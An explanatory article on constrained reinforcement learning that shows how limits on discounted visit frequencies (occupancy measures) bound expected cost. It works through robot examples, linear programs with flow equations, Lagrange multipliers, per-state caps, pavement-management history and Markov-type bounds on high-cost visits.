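# How limits on visit frequencies bound expected cost in constrained reinforcement learning

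## Policies, costs and visit frequencies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Cost usually represents danger or damage, such as a collision, a moment above the speed limit or a step inside an area where people are walking. A limit on expected cost corresponds exactly to a limit on where the agent spends its time.

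### A delivery robot

For example, a robot might repeatedly carry parcels from a depot to a customer. From the depot, it can cut through a crowded square or take a side street and deliver the parcel late. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that both routes take one step and that the robot is back at the depot on the next step.

The robot's *state* at a given step is its location, which is the depot, the square or the side street. Its *action* is what it does there. At the depot it picks a route, and elsewhere it can only drive on. *Transition* probabilities give the chance of each next state, given only the present state and action. Here every transition is certain, though a real robot might sometimes find the side street closed. The *reward* is 1 for a parcel that goes through the square and 0.6 for one that arrives late by the side street. The *cost* is 1 for each step in the square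 and 0 everywhere else. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. This robot has a choice only at the depot, so a single number p, the probability of heading for the square, determines its policy.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who subtracts the cost from the reward as a penalty cannot check, before training, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. In the robot example, the best policy always cuts through the square if the penalty is below 0.4 per step there, and never does if it is above 0.4. No penalty makes cutting through on one trip in five the only best policy, yet that may be just what the city has agreed to tolerate. With a constraint, the designer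 can state that requirement directly.

Most of the theory adds up rewards and costs over a long run using a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. Step t gets the weight γᵗ, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as the same cost at step 0. The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), called the *effective horizon*, which is 100 in this example.

These pieces make up a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a framework that Ray and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's work of the 1990s. In the form that *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses, the task is to

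maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ b.

Here r is the reward, c is the cost and b is the *budget*. E is the average over the starting state, the policy's choices and the transitions. J_C is the *expected cost*, and a policy that keeps it within the budget is *feasible*. If the cost of each step is at most M, then J_C is at most M/(1−γ). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows several costs, each with its own threshold, and counts a policy as feasible only if it meets every threshold. One cost is enough for what follows.

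### From total cost to visit frequencies

The definition of J_C follows the robot through time and adds up what it pays at each step. The same total comes out of a different kind of bookkeeping, which asks how often the robot is in each place and what that place costs. The record of "how often" is the *occupancy measure*:

d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The occupancy of a state-action pair (s, a) is found by taking the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t, weighting it by γᵗ, summing over all steps, and multiplying by (1−γ). The factor (1−γ) makes the occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the weights (1−γ)γᵗ form a probability distribution over time, the geometric distribution. So if an observer has a 1% chance at every step (for γ = 0.99) of stopping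 the robot and recording its state and action, the occupancy of a pair is the probability that the observer records that pair.

The delivery robot starts at the depot and can be in the square only at odd steps, each time with probability p. Its occupancy of the square is therefore

(1−γ) p (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = pγ/(1+γ) ≈ 0.497p.

Without discounting, we would expect p/2. The discounted figure is slightly lower because the agent starts at the depot and early steps carry more weight. The difference hardly matters in this example, but discounting strongly favours early steps. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of the total weight.

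Now for the identity on which everything later depends. At a fixed step t, the expected cost is the cost of each pair times the probability of that pair, so

J_C(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ_s,a Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) c(s,a).

The outer sum runs over time and the inner one over pairs. Since costs are never negative and the total is finite, the order of the two sums makes no difference. Put the sum over pairs on the outside, and c(s,a), which does not depend on t, comes out of the sum over time:

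J_C(π) = Σ_s,a c(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

By definition the sum over time is d_π(s,a)/(1−γ). Hence

**J_C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s,a d_π(s,a) c(s,a).**

Expected cost is the average cost under the occupancy measure, multiplied by the effective horizon. Milosevic and Scherf prove this for any bounded function of state and action, so it also holds for reward.

For the robot, the identity gives J_C ≈ 100 × 0.497p = 49.7p. A budget of 10 then allows p up to about 0.201, or roughly one trip in five through the square. Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy uses the whole budget. (In larger problems, finding the best policy takes a linear program.)

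The right-hand side depends on the policy only through d_π, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost, even if their runs unfold differently. The formula is also linear in d_π. At γ = 0.99, moving one percentage point of occupancy from a pair with cost 0 to a pair with cost 1 raises the expected cost by exactly 1. Expected cost need not be linear in the policy, however, because changing the policy's choice in one state can alter every state that follows, and the occupancies may respond in a complicated way.

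Comparing the costs of two policies therefore means comparing two distributions. The *total variation* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. For example, the TV between the occupancy measures of robots with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 is 0.4. The *support* of a distribution is the set of state-action pairs to which it assigns positive probability. If a robot always takes the side street, the square lies outside the support of its occupancy measure.

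### Conventions that papers mix up

Papers define the occupancy measure in several ways, often under the same name and sometimes with the same letter. The definitions differ in what the frequencies add up to, and a reader who confuses them can misjudge a budget by a factor of a hundred.

Some papers leave out the factor (1−γ) and use the *unnormalised* measure ρ_π = d_π/(1−γ), which adds up to the effective horizon instead of 1. This simplifies expected cost to Σ ρ_π(s,a)c(s,a), but ρ_π is a discounted number of visits rather than a share of time. Other papers count visits to states instead of state-action pairs, as Ji and colleagues do. Multiplying a state's frequency by π(a|s), the probability that the policy takes action a there, gives the frequency of the pair.

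Tasks that end after a fixed number of steps T are often modeled without discounting. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) study this case in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* and mention goods delivery as an example of a task that repeats in such episodes. They define the frequency of each state-action pair separately for every step, as the probability of that pair at that step, because the best action may depend on how much time is left. The expected cost of an episode is the sum of frequency times cost over all steps and pairs. The frequencies add up to T over an episode.

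A third possibility is to let the process run forever and take the average cost per step. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) define occupancy as the long-run fraction of time spent in each state-action pair, and average cost as the sum over all pairs of that fraction times the pair's cost. Neither definition involves a horizon. They remark that discounting fits finance, where money loses value over time, while the average weights present and future equally. For most of their analysis they assume that the process is *ergodic*, meaning that under every policy, each state can be reached from every other and the process does not fall into a fixed cycle. The long-run frequencies then do not depend on the starting state. The delivery robot breaks this assumption because it returns to the depot on every second step, but its long-run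 share of time in the square still settles at p/2.

The table shows how the same limit, an average cost of 0.1 per step, looks under each convention.

| Convention | Frequencies add up to | Expected cost | Budget equal to 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, normalised (γ = 0.99) | 1 | Σ d_π c, divided by (1−γ) | 10 |
| Discounted, unnormalised (γ = 0.99) | 100 | Σ ρ_π c | 10 |
| Finite horizon, undiscounted (T = 1,000) | 1,000 | sum of frequency × cost over all steps | 100 |
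| Long-run average | 1 | sum of long-run frequency × cost | 0.1 |

### Converting a budget

Within the discounted setting the conversion is exact. Multiply both sides of J_C ≤ b by (1−γ), and the constraint says that the average cost under d_π must not exceed

β = (1−γ)b.

This is the *per-step budget*. With γ = 0.99 and b = 10 it comes to 0.1.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts in the other direction, using the same numbers. It starts from the requirement that dangerous actions make up at most a tenth of all actions and arrives at a discounted budget of 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10. For an episode of N steps, the exact budget is this figure multiplied by (1−γᴺ). At 1,000 steps the factor is close enough to 1 to ignore, but at 100 steps it is 0.63, so the budget should be about 6.3.

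Converting between a plain count and a discounted sum requires the further assumption that costs fall evenly over the episode, which *Feasible Actor-Critic* states explicitly. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 100 dangerous steps with a cost of 1 each give a plain count of 100 wherever they fall. Their discounted cost is about 10 if they are spread evenly, 63 if they all come at the very start, and less than 0.01 if they all come at the very end, where a discounted constraint would hardly limit them. A discounted budget therefore controls the discounted time spent in danger, and it is a guide to the actual number of dangerous steps only to the extent that the costs are reasonably spread out.

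This matters because theory and experiments often use different conventions. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* notes that many safety tasks set their threshold as an undiscounted sum over an episode, even where the theory discounts, and says that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost. Suppose someone uses a limit of 20, meant for a 1,000-step episode, in a discounted constraint with γ = 0.99. The constraint then allows a cost of 0.2 per step, ten times the intended 0.02.

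### When cost is time spent in a hazard

The link between cost and time is simplest when a step costs 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside. In the sum Σ d_π(s,a)c(s,a), every pair outside the hazard then drops out and every pair inside counts in full. What remains is the occupancy of the hazard, so

J_C(π) = d_π(hazard)/(1−γ),

and the constraint J_C ≤ b says that the hazard's discounted share of time is at most β. In an undiscounted episode the expected cost is the expected number of steps inside the hazard.

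Much of the experimental work uses costs of this kind. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while keeping clear of dangerous things. Its hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not, and by default the cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ji and colleagues later rebuilt and extended the suite as Safety-Gymnasium. According to the documentation page for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, an episode stops after 1,000 steps, and at the first constrained level only the eight hazards incur a cost. (A vase stands in the arena too, but hitting it is free.)

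Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test policies on such tasks with undiscounted budgets of 20, 40 and 80. In a 1,000-step episode of the Goal task, these budgets allow the robot to spend an average of 2%, 4% or 8% of its time in hazards. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three values. Ji and colleagues use 25 in their own experiments, or 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10, or 1%. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.025 for a goal task. This is most plausibly a per-step figure, because an episode total of 0.025 would allow an average of only one hazard step in forty episodes.

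Whether a results table calls a policy "safe" thus depends on the budget. A policy that spends 30 of 1,000 steps in hazards is feasible with a budget of 40 or 80 steps, but infeasible with a budget of 10, 20 or 25. Averaging across budgets can also hide violations. Liu and colleagues divide each cost by its budget, average the ratios over budgets of 20, 40 and 80, and call an agent safe if the result is below 1. A policy that spends 30 steps in hazards regardless of the budget would score 0.875 and count as safe, even though it exceeds the budget of 20 by half.

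Restricting costs to 0 and 1 is a design choice, and some tasks use graded costs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast training, the cost of some hazards increases as the agent goes deeper into them, and the cost for a height constraint increases as the agent rises further above a set level. The identity still holds for these costs, but expected cost is no longer a count of steps. If the cost rises from 0 at the edge of a hazard to 1 at its centre, a budget of 20 allows 20 steps at the centre or 200 steps near the edge at a cost of 0.1 each. A statement about time then requires choosing a cost level and determining how often the policy exceeds it.

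## The cost constraint as a linear program

Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of visit frequencies, so we can search for the best frequencies directly and then work out the policy, as long as we can tell which frequencies a policy can produce. Most lists of frequencies don't correspond to any policy. The delivery robot, for example, cannot spend 90% of its time in the square, because it has to go back to the depot after each visit.

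### The flow equations

A robot that is in state s at step t+1 got there from some state s′ by taking some action a′ at step t. If P(s|s′,a′) is the transition probability, then

Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s) = Σ_s′,a′ P(s|s′,a′) Pr(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′).

Multiply both sides by (1−γ)γᵗ⁺¹ and add up over all steps from t = 0. The right-hand side becomes γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s|s′,a′) d_π(s′,a′). The left-hand side becomes the share of time in s, except that step 0 is missing. Step 0 contributes (1−γ)μ(s), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Adding that to both sides gives the *flow equations*, one for each state:

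**Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).**

The visit frequency of a state equals the weight of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Summing these equations over all states gives D = (1−γ) + γD, where D is the total of the frequencies, so D = 1. A separate constraint that the frequencies sum to 1 is therefore unnecessary.

By this derivation, the occupancy measure of every policy satisfies the flow equations. The converse is more useful. Take any non-negative d that satisfies them, and define a policy by dividing each pair's frequency by the total for its state:

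**π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′).**

This policy's occupancy measure is exactly d. To see why, write x(s) for the total in the denominator, so that d(s,a) = x(s)π(a|s). The flow equations then turn into

x(s) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_s′ x(s′) P_π(s|s′),

where P_π(s|s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π. The true state frequencies of π satisfy the same equations. Suppose that there were two different solutions. The starting term cancels in their difference δ, which leaves δ(s) = γ Σ_s′ δ(s′)P_π(s|s′). The absolute values of δ would then add up to at most γ times their own sum, and since γ is below 1, that sum must be zero. There is only one solution, and it belongs to π.

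In a state that the policy never visits, the formula divides zero by zero. Any action can be chosen there, because policies that differ only in unvisited states have the same occupancy measure. This is harmless if the assumed transitions are correct, but if they aren't, the robot may reach a state for which the solution specifies no action.

Tasks with a fixed number of steps need a separate set of flow equations for each step. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) writes these equations for triples of state, action and next state. The frequencies at step 1 must match the starting distribution. At each later step, the frequency of being in a state must equal the frequency of moving into it from the previous step. The same division recovers the policy at each step.

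### From frequencies to a linear program

The flow equations and the conditions d(s,a) ≥ 0 are all linear in d. With finitely many states and actions, the valid occupancy measures therefore form a *convex polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces and a finite number of corners. It is bounded because no frequency exceeds 1, and convex because a weighted average of two valid occupancy measures satisfies the same conditions.

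The cost constraint slices this polytope with one more flat face. The whole problem becomes

maximise Σ_s,a d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the flow equations, d(s,a) ≥ 0, and Σ_s,a d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ β.

This is a *linear program*: a linear quantity to maximise under linear equations and inequalities. Further costs add one inequality each.

Researchers have treated Markov decision problems as linear programs since 1960. Golabi (1983), in *A Markov Decision Modeling Approach to a Multi-Objective Maintenance Problem*, cites A. S. Manne's *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* and H. M. Wagner's *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, both from 1960, and F. D'Epenoux's 1963 paper on production and inventory. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* became the standard reference for problems with cost constraints.

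The program has one unknown for each state-action pair. A map with 10,000 locations and five actions gives 50,000 unknowns, 10,000 flow equations and one cost inequality. Solving the program also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) derives its results for finite sets of states and actions, and approximates the solution for larger or continuous problems with neural networks and samples of experience.

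### A robot with a shortcut

A two-state example illustrates the linear program. A robot starts in a state called "clear", where it can take a detour or a shortcut. The detour gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot in clear. The shortcut gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state called "crowded", which gives no reward, has a cost of 1 and returns the robot to clear on the next step. The discount factor is 0.99 and the per-step budget β is 0.1.

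Let x be the occupancy of the detour, y that of the shortcut and z that of the crowded state. The robot enters crowded only by the shortcut, one step later, so the flow equation for crowded is z = 0.99y. Since x + y + z = 1, the detour gets x = 1 − 1.99y. Only y is still free, and the program shrinks to

maximise x + 3y = 1 + 1.01y  subject to  0.99y ≤ 0.1.

Reward rises with y, so the robot should use the whole budget, which gives y = 0.1/0.99 ≈ 0.101. It then spends 10% of its discounted time in crowded and 90% in clear. The probability of taking the shortcut when in clear is 0.101/0.9 ≈ 0.112. The robot earns 1.102 per step.

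A robot that always takes the detour earns a reward of 1 per step and incurs no cost. One that always takes the shortcut earns about 1.508, but its cost of 0.497 per step is almost five times the budget.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without a cost constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but with a constraint, there may be no optimal deterministic policy. If the shortcut robot had to choose the same action every time it was in clear, the detour would be its only feasible choice, and it would lose the extra 0.102 per step.

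How much randomness a problem needs depends on the number of constraints. A linear program with a bounded region has a best solution at a corner, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as equations that hold. The flow equations contribute one equation for each visited state, since those for unvisited states reduce to 0 = 0 and do not count. Each visited state needs at least one action with a positive frequency. Without cost constraints, there can be no more positive frequencies than visited states, so each visited state has exactly one such action and the policy is deterministic.

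Each cost constraint that holds with equality allows one more positive frequency. So with K cost constraints, some best policy uses at most K actions in total beyond one per visited state. With a single constraint, that policy needs to mix two actions in at most one state. In the map with 10,000 locations, the robot might have to choose randomly at one location and follow fixed instructions at all the others. The shortcut robot has three positive frequencies, one for each of its two states and one more for its budget constraint.

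Averaging occupancy measures gives a different result from averaging policies. Suppose a fleet operator randomly assigns 20.1% of the robots to always take the shortcut and the rest to always take the detour. The fleet's average cost is 0.201 × 0.497 = 0.1, exactly on budget, and its occupancy measure is the one just computed. If each robot instead takes the shortcut with probability 0.201 every time it is in clear, the cost rises to 0.166 and exceeds the budget. The correct probability per visit is 0.112. It is lower because robots that always take the shortcut spend only about half their time in clear, so they make fewer choices there than the others.

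The robot needs to choose at random only because it sees nothing but its present state. If it also kept count, it could take eight detours, then the shortcut, and repeat. That schedule averages a cost of 0.096 and a reward of 1.097 per step, and the reward is only slightly less than that of the best randomised policy. In a large problem, though, a counter multiplies the number of states, so a single random choice is much simpler.

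For problems with several rewards, Li and colleagues prove that the combinations of total rewards that safe policies can reach form a convex polytope, provided that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The proof relies on randomised policies. For the shortcut robot, the two deterministic policies are isolated points on a plot of reward against cost, and randomising between them can reach any point on the straight line that joins them.

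### The price of a unit of cost

For any per-step budget β up to 0.497, the shortcut robot's best reward per step is

1 + (1.01/0.99)β ≈ 1 + 1.02β.

The slope is the *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. It is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the budget grows. The rate is the same for discounted totals, where raising b from 10 to 11 raises the best J_R from 110.2 to about 111.2. Above 0.497, the robot already takes the shortcut at every opportunity, so more budget adds no reward and λ is 0.

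The same number turns the constrained problem into one with a penalty. Give the robot the reward r − λc instead of r, and drop the budget. Starting from clear, two detours earn 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The shortcut followed by the crowded state earns 3 − 0.99λ. Either way the robot is back in clear two steps later, so nothing else differs. The two options are equal when

λ = (3 − 1.99)/0.99 = 1.01/0.99 ≈ 1.02.

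With the multiplier at that value, every policy earns an average of 1 per step after the penalty, whether it takes the shortcut always, never or with probability 0.112, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. If the multiplier is slightly lower, the shortcut is always better, and if it is slightly higher, the detour is. The same problem arose with the delivery robot, where no penalty singled out one trip in five. The multiplier gives the correct penalty, but the budget is still needed to determine how often the robot should take the shortcut.

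If the best policy under the penalised reward mixes two actions in a state, both actions must be equally good there. Otherwise the robot could gain by dropping the worse one.

De Cooman and Suykens prove that the best feasible policy always maximises the penalised reward at the right multipliers. A policy that violates a constraint can also maximise it, although they state in their summary that this is impossible. In the shortcut robot example, always taking the shortcut is as good as any other policy under the penalised reward at λ ≈ 1.02, yet it exceeds the budget almost fivefold. An engineer who finds the right multiplier and then trains an ordinary deterministic policy on the penalised reward can end up with this policy.

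Multipliers can also certify that a solution is the best one. Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, which here has one unknown v(s) for each state and one λ for the budget:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)v(s) + λβ

subject to λ ≥ 0 and v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every pair.

To connect the two programs, multiply each inequality for v by d(s,a), where d is the occupancy measure of any feasible policy, and add them all up. By the flow equations, the terms with v collapse to (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)v(s). What remains is

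Σ d r ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)v(s) + λ Σ d c ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s μ(s)v(s) + λβ.

So any v and λ that satisfy the dual's conditions put a ceiling on the reward of every feasible policy. For the shortcut robot, v = 100 in clear, v = 97.98 in crowded and λ = 1.0202 satisfy them, and the ceiling is 0.01 × 100 + 1.0202 × 0.1 = 1.102. The policy found earlier earns just that, so no feasible policy can beat it. (De Cooman and Suykens use the names the other way round from most work on CMDPs: they call the program over frequencies the dual and the program over values the primal.)

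A constraint affects the reward only if the best policy uses up the constraint's budget. De Cooman and Suykens show that a constraint with budget to spare has a multiplier of zero. If no policy can satisfy the constraints, some multiplier grows without limit. Suppose the shortcut robot starts in crowded rather than in clear. Its first step then costs 0.01 in per-step terms, whatever it does afterwards. With β = 0.005, the problem therefore has no solution, however large the penalty.

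### Caps on individual visits

A limit on expected cost caps a weighted total of visit frequencies but doesn't control where the policy incurs the cost. A city, for example, might want to keep robots from crowding any one street, even if the total over all streets is acceptable. The linear program can express this too, with a separate cap d(s,a) ≤ u(s,a) for each state-action pair that matters, or a cap on the sum of d(s,a) over actions if the limit applies to a state.

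Suppose the shortcut robot gets a second shortcut, which gives a reward of 2.5 and leads through a market. Crossing the market takes one step and has a cost of 1, like crossing the first crowded place. With a single budget of 0.1, the robot never uses the market, because the old shortcut adds 1.02 of reward per unit of cost and the new one adds only 0.52. If each place instead has its own cap of 0.05, the robot reaches both caps. The total cost is still 0.1, but the reward falls from 1.102 to 1.077 per step. Two constraints now bind, so the robot mixes three actions in the clear state, and there are two Lagrange multipliers, 1.02 for the first crowded place and 0.52 for the market.

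The two kinds of limit diverge further when costs differ. If a step in the market costs only 0.2, then under a total budget of 0.1 the robot can and will go that way on practically every trip, spending almost half its time there. A cap of 0.05 on how often it visits the market applies whatever a step there costs. A total budget makes sense when harms add up and one kind can substitute for another, as with wear on a machine. When people in different places bear the harm, a total budget can let all of it fall on one group.

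De Cooman and Suykens put these limits in a common framework, which also covers limits on how often the policy may choose an action once it is in a state. Each limit is linear in d, and each changes the reward in its own way when it binds:

| Limit | Linear inequality | Change in reward when it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Σ_s,a d(s,a)c(s,a) ≤ β | −λc(s,a) for every pair |
| Visits to one pair | d(s,a) ≤ u | −λ for that pair |
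| Visits to one state | Σ_a d(s,a) ≤ u | −λ for every action in that state |
| Probability q of one action in a state | d(s,a) ≤ q Σ_a′ d(s,a′) | −λ(1−q) for that action, +λq for the others in the state |

Their framework also includes lower bounds, which add a bonus to the reward for pairs that the policy would otherwise visit too rarely. Their training method adjusts the bonuses and penalties while the policy learns.

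Separate caps can easily be impossible to meet. If they cover every state, they must add up to at least 1, since the robot has to spend its time somewhere, but De Cooman and Suykens point out that this is not enough. In the original shortcut problem, caps of 0.5 on clear and 0.6 on crowded add up to 1.1, yet no policy satisfies both, because even a robot that takes the shortcut every time spends 50.3% of its discounted time in clear. If the transition probabilities are known, one can use the flow equations to find such conflicts before training.

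Li and colleagues distinguish cumulative constraints, which limit the total cost over an episode, from stepwise constraints, which each limit the cost at a single time step. Both are linear in the visit frequencies at each time step. A stepwise constraint prevents the policy from concentrating all of an episode's allowed cost in one dangerous step, but it limits an average over many runs, so a single run can still exceed it.

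### Road maintenance in Arizona and Alaska

Highway departments were using these programs decades before reinforcement learning researchers took up safety constraints. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, describe a system that recommended maintenance for each mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. Wang and Zaniewski explain in *20/30 Hindsight* (1996) that a Markov process models how traffic and weather wear down the pavement and how far various levels of funding improve it. A linear program then minimises the cost of keeping the network at specified standards, so spending is the objective and the constraints protect road condition, the reverse of the robot example. A standard that allowed at most 5% of miles to be in poor condition, for instance, would cap the summed frequencies of all the poor states.

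The link to visit frequencies is explicit in Alaska's related system, which Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni describe in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*. Its unknowns are the proportions of road segments in each condition, together with the repair each group receives. A segment is one mile long, and its condition is a combination such as a certain roughness and a certain percentage of cracking. The state has more than 70 categories of road, which differ in traffic, climate and the ground beneath them. The department can either fix the budget and maximise road quality, or fix the quality and minimise cost.

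In such a network, engineers can apply a randomised policy without making random choices. If the solution assigns probability 0.3 to resurfacing a cracked road, they can resurface 30% of the miles in that condition.

Alaska's program computes a long-term policy under which the proportions stay constant from year to year, and a short-term policy that brings the network to that state. The long-term policy corresponds to the long-run average convention and the short-term policy to a finite horizon. Committees of senior officials chose the target conditions, which committed the department to a particular level of spending. They chose to reach the targets in ten years rather than six, which would have cost about 20% more.

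Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, who developed the Arizona system, reported that it saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecast savings of another $101 million over the following four years. For Alaska, Johnson and colleagues estimated the saving at $3.9 million a year, or 12.1% of a $32.2 million budget. They studied ten years of spending on the two largest categories of road, extended the result to the rest, and compared it with the cost of the program's long-term policy. They think most of the saving came from better timing. The department used to rebuild a whole stretch at once because its parts were the same age, while the program identified the individual miles that needed work.

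Arizona eventually switched to other software. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006) report in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System* that the probabilistic tools had been adequate for the department's original requirements, but that it now also wanted a system to support day-to-day maintenance operations.

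## Proofs that high-cost visits bound total cost

When costs are graded, the total cost does not show how much time a robot spends on its highest-cost steps. Two inequalities partly link cost to time, using only a chosen cost level, the share of time the cost is above it, and the largest possible cost of a single step.

### Splitting the average cost

Let M be the largest cost of any step, and choose a *threshold* τ between 0 and M. The *high-cost set* H contains every state-action pair whose cost exceeds τ, and the remaining pairs form the *low-cost set*. The *high-cost share*, m = d_π(H), is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in H, leaving 1 − m for the low-cost set.

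The average cost per step, (1−γ)J_C, is the sum of what the policy pays in each set:

(1−γ)J_C(π) = Σ_H d_π(s,a)c(s,a) + Σ_low d_π(s,a)c(s,a).

Costs in H lie between τ and M, so the sum over H is at least τm and at most Mm. Costs in the low-cost set lie between 0 and τ, so the sum over that set is at least 0 and at most τ(1−m). Adding these limits gives

**τm ≤ (1−γ)J_C(π) ≤ τ + (M−τ)m.**

Suppose M = 1 and τ = 0.05, and a robot spends 4% of its discounted time in H. Its average cost per step is then between 0.002 and 0.088, so with γ = 0.99, its expected cost J_C is between 0.2 and 8.8.

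The proof does not use the transition probabilities or how the policy picks its actions. It requires only that the frequencies be non-negative and add up to 1, so it also applies to long-run averages and to the frequencies in an episode of T steps, once these are divided by T.

Both inequalities are standard results about random variables. If the robot is stopped at a random step t, chosen with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, the cost of that step has mean (1−γ)J_C and exceeds τ with probability m. Dufour (2022), in *Properties of moments of random variables*, shows that a random variable between 0 and M with mean μ exceeds τ with probability at least (μ−τ)/(M−τ) and at most μ/τ. Solving the minimum probability for μ gives the upper bound on cost, and solving the maximum probability gives the lower bound.

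### A share that guarantees feasibility

A policy is feasible if its average cost per step is within the per-step budget β = (1−γ)b. The upper bound τ + (M−τ)m is at most β exactly when

**m ≤ (β−τ)/(M−τ).**

Any policy that meets this condition is feasible, however it divides its time within each set. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy that fails it may still be feasible.

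The condition is useful only if τ is below β. The proof has to allow for low-cost steps that cost as much as τ. If τ equals β, such steps can use up the whole budget and leave none for H, so the condition requires m = 0. If τ is above β, no policy can meet the condition.

The table shows the permitted high-cost share for a per-step budget of 0.1.

| Maximum cost M | τ = 0 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
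| 1 | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.050% | 0.010% |

In an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, the middle column permits an average of about 53 high-cost steps for M = 1, five for M = 10 and one every two episodes for M = 100. The permitted share is almost inversely proportional to M because any step in H might have the highest possible cost. If costs have no upper limit, no positive share can guarantee a bound on expected cost. An engineer can always lower M by capping the cost function, for example by recording every collision as 10, but this makes the guarantee easier to obtain without making serious collisions less harmful.

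The upper bound is exact when every high-cost pair the policy visits costs M and every low-cost pair it visits costs τ. For example, a pump might have one state and two settings, a gentle one that costs 0.05 per step for wear and a hard one that costs 1. If it runs hard with probability m at each step, its average cost is 0.05 + 0.95m, which equals the upper bound. If m is above 5.3%, the average cost exceeds the budget of 0.1. So no looser limit on high-cost visits can guarantee that the policy stays within budget in every problem with the same β, τ and M.

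A particular problem may permit a larger share of high-cost visits, because its transitions may rule out such an extreme mixture of costs. If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can find the exact limit. The program maximises the average cost over all valid occupancy measures whose high-cost share is at most m. The limit is the largest m for which this maximum stays within β.

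### A share that no feasible policy exceeds

The lower bound works in the other direction. If a policy is feasible, then τm ≤ (1−γ)J_C ≤ β, and so

**m ≤ β/τ.**

This is Markov's inequality. The condition is necessary, so a policy that fails it cannot be feasible. It rules out policies only when τ is above β, because no share exceeds 1. With β = 0.1, a feasible policy spends at most 20% of its discounted time on steps that cost more than 0.5, and at most 1% on steps that cost more than 10. The limit does not depend on the maximum cost M, so it holds even when M is unknown.

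A policy can meet the condition and still be infeasible. For example, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 on 15% of its steps and no cost on the rest stays below the 20% limit on steps with costs above 0.5, but its average cost of 0.15 exceeds the allowed average.

The 20% limit cannot be lowered in general either. A policy stays within the budget if it incurs a cost slightly above 0.5 on almost 20% of its steps and no cost on the rest. Dufour proves that Markov's inequality holds with equality for a variable that is always 0 or the threshold. Because H contains only costs strictly above τ, a policy can come arbitrarily close to the limit without reaching it.

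A designer can limit large costs more tightly by constraining the average of the squared cost, c². If that average may be at most 0.01, Markov's inequality implies that steps costing more than 0.5 take up at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of the time, compared with 20% under the original constraint. The average of c is still at most √0.01 = 0.1, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The squared constraint is therefore stricter than the original, and it reduces reward most in problems where a few high-cost steps earn a lot.

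### Why one threshold cannot give both

The sufficient condition requires a threshold τ below β, and the necessary condition requires τ above β. When τ = β, the sufficient condition allows no high-cost visits, while the necessary condition allows any share of visits to be high-cost.

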